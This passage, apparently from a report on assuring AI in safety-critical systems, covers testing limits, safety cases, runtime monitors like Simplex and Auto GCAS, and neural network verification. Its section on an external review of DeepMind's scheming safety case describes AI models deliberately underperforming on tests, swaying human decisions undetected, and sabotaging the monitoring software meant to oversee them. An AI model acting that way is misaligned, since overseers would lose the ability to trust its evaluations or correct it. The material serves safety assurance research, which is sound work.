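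Waymo's safety analysis covers city streets in places without much snow, and leaves out freeways because the company had driven few miles on them. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a similar concern, that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes a video of a Waymo trying to pass patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department called the incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused its freeway rides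 nationwide.

Freeway construction zones are ordinary, and a human driver understands a row of cones or a patrol car weaving across the lanes. But Waymo's safety record contained little evidence about these situations, and even a billion more miles on city streets would have done little to reveal the problem.

The episode also illustrates a second assumption, that the system stays the same. Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but the incursions continued. If the repair had worked, the miles driven before it would have been evidence about a different version of the software. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, which gives the analysis enough data but hides any differences between releases. Its total rose by about 50 million miles between March and June. Even if nobody died, a release used only for those three months could not be shown to have a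 death rate below 6 per 100 million miles.

Miles driven before an update still count as evidence if the new version is probably no worse. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death before an update. If the assessor is 99% confident that the update did not make the car more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the original version needed, because the old record does not reduce the doubt about the update.

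Testers must also notice failures. If they detect only half of them, a clean record gives a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. Testers can easily overlook a failure that happens to do no harm, though a death on the road is hard to miss. Waymo's cars record their own collisions, whereas police never learn of about a third of injury crashes involving human drivers. Waymo corrects for this underreporting in its figures for injuries of any severity but not in its figures for serious injuries, so the latter may make its cars look slightly worse than they are.

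It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a decision was a failure. If a safety monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that testers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and that the answer depends on the model they use. They also found that when records count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, assessors who try to use them cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

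The rule of 3/n applies only to inputs that arise by chance, so it fails more completely when an attacker chooses them. If one image in a trillion makes an air-defence system ignore a missile, random testing will almost certainly never find it. An enemy who finds it can use it every time, so the failure rate under attack could be close to 100%. Testers can hire people to search for such inputs, but an unsuccessful search does not establish the probability of an attack succeeding, because the next attacker may be more skilled or have a better method.

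### Simulation and rare-event sampling

Testers can reach rare situations sooner by creating them. The overall death rate is a sum over all the situations a car may meet:

$$P(\text{death per mile}) = \sum_{s} P(s) \times P(\text{death} \mid s)$$

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked truck once in 10 million miles. Testers can simulate this 30,000 times, with different speeds, distances and lighting. If the car never hits the child, the chance of a collision in this situation is at most one in 10,000, so the situation contributes no more than one death in 100 billion miles. It would take 300 billion miles of ordinary driving to show the same. Importance sampling applies this idea to a range of conditions. It makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than on the road, then divides the weight of each failure by how many times more common its condition is.

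The gain is very large, but it depends on three things the simulation cannot check. If children run out once in 100,000 miles, the contribution is a hundred times larger than calculated. If the simulated camera images are cleaner than real ones, the car may brake in the simulator but not on the street. The sum also leaves out any situation nobody thought to simulate. Salako and Muhammad similarly note that these accelerated methods typically need detailed data or validated models.

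Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had occurred between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the expectation that the software would reduce deaths, since it does not repeat the mistakes that kill people now. But every case began with a human error, so the exercise could not reveal kinds of fatal error that only the software would make.

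Stress testing has a weaker basis for software than for bridges. A bridge that holds twice its normal traffic will generally hold lighter loads too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no comparable scale of stress, because its failures come from particular combinations of events. They regard stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs. It is valuable for that, and developers can rerun the same difficult cases on every new release, whereas they cannot repeat 271 million miles of driving each time.

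Another response is to gather the evidence during use. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a form of staged release in which a fleet of self-driving cars grows as it accumulates miles without failures. This works for cars because a single crash kills few people and the company can withdraw the fleet after the first one. If a system's first failure could destroy a reactor or start a war, however, its operators would learn that it was unsafe only from the catastrophe they were trying to prevent.

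## Safety cases and what makes one convincing

An assessor who already has good reason to trust a system can accept far less testing, but that trust needs a justification, which engineers set out in a safety case. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

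### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "this pump is safe enough for home use", which is usually too broad to test directly. The developer splits it into narrower subclaims, and splits those again, until a test result, an analysis or a record can support each one. At every split, the developer also explains why the subclaims are enough to establish the claim they came from.

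Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most widely used notation for this. In GSN, a claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, and evidence is a "solution" in a circle. A parallelogram holds a "strategy", the reasoning that splits a goal into smaller ones. Black-headed arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it, and white-headed arrows link the goal to its context, such as the patients the claim covers. A hollow diamond marks a goal that the developer has yet to finish.

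A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, so a diagram helps reviewers find what each claim depends on. A diagram can also expose a missing argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template on AI and hacking that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack", with no argument for why the evidence is enough.

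### A safety case for an insulin controller

In a closed-loop insulin controller for people with type 1 diabetes, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a learned program chooses a dose, and a pump delivers it, even while the patient sleeps. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to kill the patient, and nobody can remove the insulin once the pump has delivered it. A patient who wakes in time can eat sugar, but one who sleeps through the alarm cannot intervene.

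The manufacturer's top claim might be that, with software version 4.2 and one named sensor and pump, adults at home have a severe low on no more than one night in 10,000. It could support this with three subclaims (the figures are invented):

| Subclaim | Evidence | Why the evidence should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The learned program doses safely when the glucose reading is correct | 60,000 simulated nights without a severe low, and a trial with 300 adults | The trial results match the simulator's, and zero in 60,000 gives an upper bound of one in 20,000 |
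| A separate limiter, without machine learning, stops the insulin when the reading is low and caps each hour's dose | A mathematical proof that the code follows this rule, and bench tests on the pump | The rule is simple enough to write down completely |
| The sensor's reading is close to the true glucose level | A study of 200 adults who wore the sensor while nurses took blood samples | The 200 adults resemble future users |

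Now a reviewer points out that paracetamol makes some glucose sensors read too high, and that the study of 200 adults excluded anyone who had taken it. A patient whose glucose is really 4 millimoles per litre, near the bottom of the healthy range, might get a reading of 9. The learned program would respond with more insulin. The limiter uses the same sensor, so it would allow the extra insulin up to its hourly cap.

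This is a defeater, and the table contains no evidence that addresses it. If patients take paracetamol one night in 50, and one in 200 of those nights ends in a severe low, paracetamol alone uses up the whole allowance of one in 10,000. The true figure for those nights might be one in 200 or one in 200,000, but nobody has tested it.

The manufacturer could test the sensor on people who have taken paracetamol, choose a sensor that the drug doesn't affect, or lower the hourly cap. It could also narrow the top claim to people who don't take paracetamol, but then it would need evidence that people heed the warning even when they have a headache at night. If it does none of these, it has to state that the doubt remains and explain why the risk is acceptable.

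### Collecting evidence for a learned component

A safety case that includes a learned program needs evidence about how the team built the program as well as how it performed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that researchers at the University of York developed for collecting this evidence. The method divides the work into six stages, and the team writes part of the safety argument at the end of each.

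1. Scoping. The team works out what the learned component must do for the whole system to be safe. It can ask less of the component if another safeguard or a person will catch some errors, but it has to allow for automation bias.
2. Safety requirements. The team turns each duty into something measurable. For a car, "identify pedestrians near the crossing" might become a rule that the box the software draws around a person is at most 10% larger than necessary. Requirements should also reflect the harm, since reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30.
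3. Data. The team specifies what would make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then gathers separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from male patients.
4. Learning. The team trains the model and tests it on the internal test set.
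5. Verification. The team uses the verification set to check whether the model meets its safety requirements.
6. Deployment. The team installs the model in the full system and tests them together.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The whole process yields 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians.

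AMLAS covers only the learned component, so somebody else has to decide how much risk is acceptable and show that the rest of the system is safe. AMLAS also mainly addresses models trained on a fixed set of examples before use. York has since combined it with methods for whole systems and for ethics in what it calls the BIG Argument. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* presents this combined approach as suitable for the most advanced general models too.

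A hazard can most easily be overlooked at the second stage. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people want from a system and the requirements they manage to write down. If the insulin team never writes a requirement about paracetamol, it has no reason to collect data on the drug or test for its effects, and the hazard can remain even if every later stage is carried out perfectly.

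In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) address such gaps, which developers would have to close to assure autonomous AI as well as they assure conventional safety-critical systems. They trace the gaps to uncertainty in the safety argument and recommend causal models of the system and its surroundings. Developers can use these models to judge more confidently whether the requirements are complete and consistent, and to choose better tests.

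For the insulin controller, the model could be a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Illness leads people to take paracetamol, which raises the sensor reading and therefore the dose. Illness also makes people eat less, which lowers their glucose. The diagram shows that both dangers tend to occur on the same night, so a team that tested them separately would underestimate the risk. But the diagram can't include causes the team doesn't know about. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will always remain in complex settings, and advise developers to keep revisiting the argument and be open about how strong it is.

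### Assurance 2.0 and the weight of evidence

In many existing safety cases, the subclaims strongly suggest the claim above them without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) designed a stricter kind of safety case, called Assurance 2.0, in which a claim has to be true if its subclaims are. This usually requires an extra claim about the step itself, called a side-claim. For the insulin controller, the side-claim would be that the three subclaims cover every way in which a patient could have a severe low. Once the manufacturer has written that down, a reviewer can see that it is false, because a patient might also inject insulin by hand, which the controller would not detect.

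They also want assessors to weigh evidence by asking how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

$$\frac{P(e \mid c) - P(e \mid \text{not } c)}{P(e \mid c) + P(e \mid \text{not } c)}$$

Suppose a safe insulin controller would pass a simulator test 95% of the time and an unsafe one would pass 60% of the time. The measure is 0.23, so a pass is weak evidence. If a safe controller would pass a trial with paracetamol 90% of the time and an unsafe one only 5%, the measure is 0.89. The harder test provides much better evidence, even though a safe controller is slightly less likely to pass it. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend asking the question informally, with answers such as "low" or "high", because the probabilities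 are hard to estimate.

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess confidence in a case by checking its logic, estimating probabilities, searching for defeaters and judging the risks that remain. The standard for accepting a case is that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Some doubts can stay, but only if somebody has consciously judged them tolerable and recorded that judgement in the case.

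In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend, for general use, two calculations they once recommended for expressing confidence in a top claim as one number. The first multiplies the confidence in each subclaim, so an assessor who is 95% confident in each of the three insulin subclaims would report 86% confidence in the top claim. The second, more cautious calculation adds up the three 5% doubts and gives 85%. They changed their recommendation because the results fall as an argument grows and hardly depend on what it contains. For a hundred subclaims held with 99% confidence each, multiplication gives 37% and adding the doubts gives zero. A developer could therefore improve the score by leaving subclaims out.

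Multiplying confidence in the subclaims also lowers the result when extra support is added. Suppose testing would reveal 90% of the faults that worry an assessor, and a separate analysis of the code would also reveal 90%. Multiplying gives 81%, although the two methods together would reveal at least 90%, and 99% if they miss faults independently. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method therefore uses different formulas depending on how the subclaims are related. They apply it only after checking the logic and challenging the argument, and still regard it as secondary.

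They don't think avoiding numbers solves the problem. Officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on risk figures that left out engineers' serious doubts about seals in cold weather.

Assurance 2.0 also doesn't specify how much confidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to a case about the misuse of AI for hacking, concludes that practitioners have to propose their own thresholds. The remaining doubt there was whether detection would come in time. For the sake of the exercise, the paper treats this doubt as minor and weighs the evidence without it, but a doubt about timing is seldom minor when the harm is irreversible.

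### Paper exercises and confirmation bias

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk from fuel leaking near a hot-air duct and prevented the loss. He found that BAE Systems, which prepared the case, had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified when it presented the work as finished. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for 30 years, so the safety case became a paper exercise.

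Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says the safety case format encourages confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Leveson thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

She has also criticised the lack of evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Such evidence is hard to get because major accidents are rare and governments usually introduce safety cases along with other changes. Britain required them for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. But it also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and made companies fit emergency valves to pipelines, so nobody can say how much the safety cases contributed.

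Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, not abolish them, and defenders of safety cases make a similar reply to Leveson. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that confirmation bias is a natural concern. They consider diligent outside review a good defence, but it usually happens only occasionally, and mostly near the end of the work. Assurance 2.0 therefore builds Leveson's advice into the safety case by asking developers to search for defeaters from the start and encouraging them to write a counter-case, a full argument that the top claim is false.

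A systematic search covers two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a series of episodes of severe low blood sugar in the insulin trial. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, as when the sensor study left out people who had taken paracetamol. Undercutting defeaters are easier to dismiss because the claim might still be true.

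*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, covering what it challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, and how the developer will deal with it. The example is a drone that combines radar, cameras and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that several sensors would be more reliable than one. But in glare or partial cloud, the sensors disagreed and the drone switched between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. According to the card, the proposed fix isn't available for every model of drone.

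Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer lists and answers many minor doubts but leaves out a serious one. A long list of answered defeaters is therefore reassuring only if someone independent has looked for more. These replies deal with confirmation bias better than with the missing accident data, so a regulator who requires safety cases still relies mainly on the reasoning behind them.

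### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked this combination.

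*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes an attempt to challenge this argument using Assurance 2.0. The paper came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They first read it separately to avoid influencing each other, then checked its logic, worked out how the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases. Many of the problems they found were already in their first notes, so even a short review by experienced people may be worthwhile.

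DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident. They also found that many of the tests overlapped, with nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depending on whether the model noticed it had to change a configuration file. According to one counter-case, such results cannot establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, partly because a capable model might deliberately do badly on the tests.

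Another counter-case challenged the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had assumed that ordinary supervision of employees prevents severe harm, so an AI under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth to cause any. The reviewers replied that the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures did enormous damage without any stealth. DeepMind had not specified who would review the AI's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the system down. An AI can also produce more work than people can check. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. If AI also helps to write the monitoring software, a scheming model may be able to sabotage the oversight itself.

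The remaining counter-case was about relying on product tests alone. Test results carry over to later versions only if the company controls changes and repeats the tests. Reviewers also need to know that nobody, including the model, has tampered with the test software. Good scores cannot show that managers will keep safeguards in place under commercial pressure, or that staff can report problems without blame. The aviation and nuclear industries look for evidence about the organisation as well as the product, and DeepMind's case provided almost none about the organisation.

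The counter-cases show only that DeepMind's argument did not rule out severe harm from Gemini, not that Gemini would have caused it. Bloomfield helped design the review, and some of the objections in it are about departures from the format he prefers. Rushby notes that DeepMind's case does not follow any specific method. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. The objections about oversight and testing hold regardless of the format DeepMind used.

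Timing may be harder to fix than any of these faults. DeepMind meant its case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, and a three-month review would have taken up most of that period.

### General-purpose models and AI reviewers

An insulin controller has one job, whereas a general-purpose model may have many, from drafting letters to operating software. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional safety cases do not transfer directly to such models. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Many tasks have no agreed set of right answers. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control when that model changes.

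Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for these situations. Where there are no agreed answers, for example, a developer can argue that the AI is no worse than the process it replaces. They acknowledge that often nobody has formally certified the existing process either, which weakens the comparison. They apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. They also want developers to connect safety claims to live measurements and update the case whenever the model changes.

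Feakins and colleagues think that more of the traditional method transfers. In their view, AI developers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the hazard analysis that should come with it. Developers tend to write the case after the model is finished, which is too late for it to inform decisions such as whether to include material on chemical weapons in the training data. The two positions are largely compatible. A developer can analyse hazards before training, but will have to reopen the argument if it discovers new abilities afterwards.

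Frequently reopening a safety case would require a lot of reviewing, and AI might help. Yu and colleagues asked four language models to review GSN safety cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing against set criteria. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models could find and describe some flaws, but they sometimes made things up or gave advice too general to use. The researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. Today's models are much stronger and may well make fewer of these mistakes.

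A stronger AI reviewer could still miss what the developer missed, especially if the developer used a similar model to write the case, since language models often make the same errors. A regulator could measure this by planting gaps in old safety cases, such as a sensor study that excluded people on a common drug, and counting how many the reviewer finds.

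## Verified safeguards around an unverified AI

Outside reviewers may need months to examine a safety case, and the developer can change the AI in that time. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by making the safety argument depend on the AI as little as possible. In runtime assurance, a simple verified monitor switches control from a complex component to a fallback before the system can leave safe limits. Engineers have to show that the monitor and the fallback work, but they don't have to verify the AI.

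### The switching rule

The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, came from Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers safely on critical systems. It has four parts:

- The complex controller, which may be a neural network, usually does the job well, but nobody has proved that it is safe.
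- The fallback controller is simpler and performs less well. It might only brake, or open a cooling valve, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods.
- The monitor, which engineers also verify, checks the state of the system and the complex controller's next command.
- The switching rule determines which controller's command takes effect.

The monitor has to act before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. A state is recoverable only if the fallback can still reach safety from it without crossing a limit on the way. If a car is at distance d from the wall and can brake at rate a, its speed v must satisfy:

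$$v \le \sqrt{2ad}$$

At 50 metres, with brakes that slow the vehicle by 8 metres per second every second, the highest recoverable speed is about 28 metres per second (102 km/h).

Let R be the set of all recoverable states, x the current state and u the AI's command. Wind, friction and sensor errors mean that one command can lead to different results, so let N(x, u) be the set of all states the system might be in at the next check. The switching rule is:

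$$
\text{command carried out} =
\begin{cases}
u & \text{if } N(x,u) \subseteq R \\
\text{the fallback's command} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The monitor hands control to the fallback unless every possible next state is recoverable, meaning that the fallback could still reach safety from it. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, because either the AI's command is certain to lead to another recoverable state or the fallback takes over from the current one. This holds however the AI chose its command, so it applies to a badly trained AI as well as a good one, and the developer can retrain the AI without repeating the proof.

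### A vessel that fails at 400°C

Suppose an AI controls a reaction in a vessel that fails at 400°C. The contents heat up by at most 2°C per second. The fallback is a cooling system, which takes 15 seconds to start working and then stops the rise at once. The monitor checks the temperature every second, and its thermometer is accurate to within 3°C. The trip point has to allow for the thermometer's error, for the rise before the next check and for the rise before cooling starts:

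$$400 - 3 - (1 \times 2) - (15 \times 2) = 365$$

The monitor must therefore trip at 365°C. If it reads just under 365°C, the true temperature may be almost 368°C. The temperature may be almost 370°C when the monitor trips one second later, and almost 400°C by the time cooling starts. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general technique of shrinking the set of recoverable states by a margin based on the fastest possible change and the time between checks.

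Because of the margin, the AI can never run the reaction at 380°C, even if that is the best temperature for it. A cooling system that starts in 5 seconds would raise the trip point to 385°C, whereas checking the temperature ten times a second would raise it by less than 2°C.

The calculation also relies on the figure of 2°C per second. If a contaminated ingredient makes the contents heat up by 3°C per second, the vessel could reach 416°C before cooling starts and fail, even though the monitor did exactly what the engineers had proved it would do.

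### Systems too complex to map in advance

With only one temperature to consider, engineers can work out the recoverable states beforehand. This is much harder for an aircraft flying among mountains, so the monitor may instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre repeatedly during the flight. If the manoeuvre would no longer work after the AI's next command, the monitor rejects it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such predictions are less accurate for longer manoeuvres. Conditions worked out beforehand are quicker to check, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that they can be too cautious and depend on an accurate mathematical description of the fallback.

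Even the fallback need not be simple or proven in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that it can be checked during operation instead. The fallback proposes a complete escape plan, and the monitor accepts the AI's command only if it can confirm that the plan would work after that command. If it can't, the system follows the last plan that passed. In simulations, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably never collided.

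A monitor for a driverless car poses a different difficulty, because it would need its own neural network to recognise a pedestrian. *Certified Control* (2021) proposes that the main controller supply evidence for each action, such as the laser measurements that show a clear lane. The monitor then only has to check the evidence, which is far easier than finding it. But the laser might miss a thin cable or a pane of glass, and the monitor would then approve a blocked lane.

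The monitor and fallback also need protection from whatever might disable the AI. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design guards only against faults in the complex controller. If the monitor, fallback and AI share an operating system, a crash can disable all of them.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the unverified controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

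In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a tight turn over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor was an attentive overseer who saw the danger and gave the right order, but could not fly the student's aircraft.

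Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli division said it had saved at least that many when announcing in December 2026 that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The US Navy also plans to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

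A count of saves isn't enough to work out how often the system fails. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 98% as the share of ground collisions the system can prevent. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in flight tests without a failure. By the rule of 3/n, this means with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about one in 560 under conditions like those of the tests.

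The designers of Auto GCAS had three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. Interference could leave pilots without protection, since one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To learn how late a recovery had to begin to avoid annoying pilots, the designers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system also does nothing during landing or refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

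Designers could not copy all of this for an AI pilot. When Auto GCAS shuts itself down after a sensor failure, a trained person is still flying the aircraft, usually safely. If an unverified AI were flying, the same failure would have to trigger a fallback that works without the sensor.

An AI might also need rescuing more often than human pilots do. Suppose a monitor prevents 98% of crashes. If pilots across a fleet would otherwise fly into the ground once a year, the monitor reduces that to about one crash every 50 years. With the same monitor, an AI that headed for the ground once a week would still crash about once a year. The Air Force's record shows that a simple automatic recovery system can work for years in service, but an operator still needs evidence about how often the AI will need it.

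For the FAA-sponsored report *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) tested a version for light aircraft over 61 flight hours. Unnecessary recoveries are more likely in civil aircraft, because certified autopilots generally pull less than twice the force of gravity and so have to begin a recovery earlier. Letting the system choose among several escape routes helped in the tests. LeClair and colleagues accept that any such system has some chance of causing a collision, and want regulators to weigh this against the crashes it prevents.

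### The ASTM F3269 practice

In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a practice for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft. The 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, gives an alternative to assuring every component during development. The AI or other complex function can remain unassured if it is surrounded by assured components: a monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that checks the data they all use. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes a similar architecture for other industries.

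The practice separates the limit that the system must never cross from the threshold that triggers a recovery. In the vessel example, these are 400°C and 365°C. Designers must account for every delay between the sensor's reading and the end of the recovery. They must also work out where the safeguard covers the aircraft, which is only where some monitor and some recovery function both work:

$$D_{\text{covered}} = D_{\text{monitor}} \cap D_{\text{recovery}}$$

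Suppose a drone's fallback is to climb, and its monitor relies on satellite navigation. The drone can't climb under a bridge, and the monitor can't determine the drone's position near a jammer, so the operator may let the AI fly only where there is open sky and a good signal. The designer can't claim protection anywhere else, even if the AI performs well there.

F3269 is also meant to let designers upgrade the AI after certification with few changes to the approval. However, it doesn't set a failure rate for the safeguard or an acceptable number of false alarms. Designers have to take the necessary level of assurance from a separate safety assessment. ASTM warns them not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

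### Proving things about a neural network

Engineers can sometimes verify the neural network itself. A verification program takes a range of inputs and a limit on the outputs. It tries to prove that every input in the range gives an output within the limit, or to find one that doesn't. Unlike testing, which can only sample the range, a proof covers every input in it.

Suppose a tiny network calculates an insulin dose from a glucose reading g:

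$$\text{dose} = 3\max(0,\, g-5) - 2\max(0,\, g-7)$$

The dose must stay below 8 units for any reading from 6 to 8. A quick method is to bound each term separately. The first term is at most 9 and the amount subtracted is at least 0, so the dose is at most 9, which is not enough to prove that it stays below 8. The verifier can then split the range at 7, where the second term switches on. Below 7, the dose is 3(g − 5), which is at most 6. Above 7, the formula simplifies to g − 1, which is at most 7. The dose therefore never exceeds 7 units.

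Each unit that can switch on or off may double the number of pieces to check, so a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ pieces. Verifiers avoid checking most of them because many units stay on or stay off throughout the range.

Much of the early work concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It relied on a large table of advice, which researchers tried to compress into 45 small networks with 300 hidden units each. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved, for example, that the networks it checked would not report the way as clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. It also found an input on which one network broke a different rule.

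But these proofs covered single pieces of advice, and a drone follows a long sequence of them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran analysed whole encounters between two aircraft. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flew straight, they found encounters that ended in a collision. The earlier proofs were correct, but they did not prove that the system would prevent collisions.

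Verification has since grown in scale. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which began in 2020, gives programs a limited time to prove or refute each claim about a network. The networks have included image classifiers with as many as 138 million weights, small transformers (the kind of network behind language models), and networks that control machines or estimate power flows in a grid. Large language models have more than a thousand times as many weights as the largest of these networks. For the large image classifiers, the claim is usually only that tiny changes to one picture won't change its label. Such a proof doesn't establish that the label is right, or that the network will label other pictures correctly.

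### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from single networks to everything an AI does in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a harmful outcome is below one in a million.

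Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop this approach. Under the original plan, AI would help experts write world models and specifications for particular uses, such as running an electricity grid. Another AI would then propose actions together with proofs of their safety. The resulting "gatekeeper" would let an AI act only within the proven limits. This is similar to runtime assurance, but uses a much more detailed model of the world than one based on a temperature and a rate of heating.

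The main objection is that a proof covers only the modelled world and the written specification. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that models of complicated physical systems, such as the human body, are too rough to support strong guarantees. Even a computer can differ from its model. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard fooled networks that a verifier had certified as robust. The verifier had assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The specification may also be wrong. A proof that an insulin controller never exceeds its hourly cap still holds when paracetamol makes the glucose sensor read too high and the patient needs no insulin.

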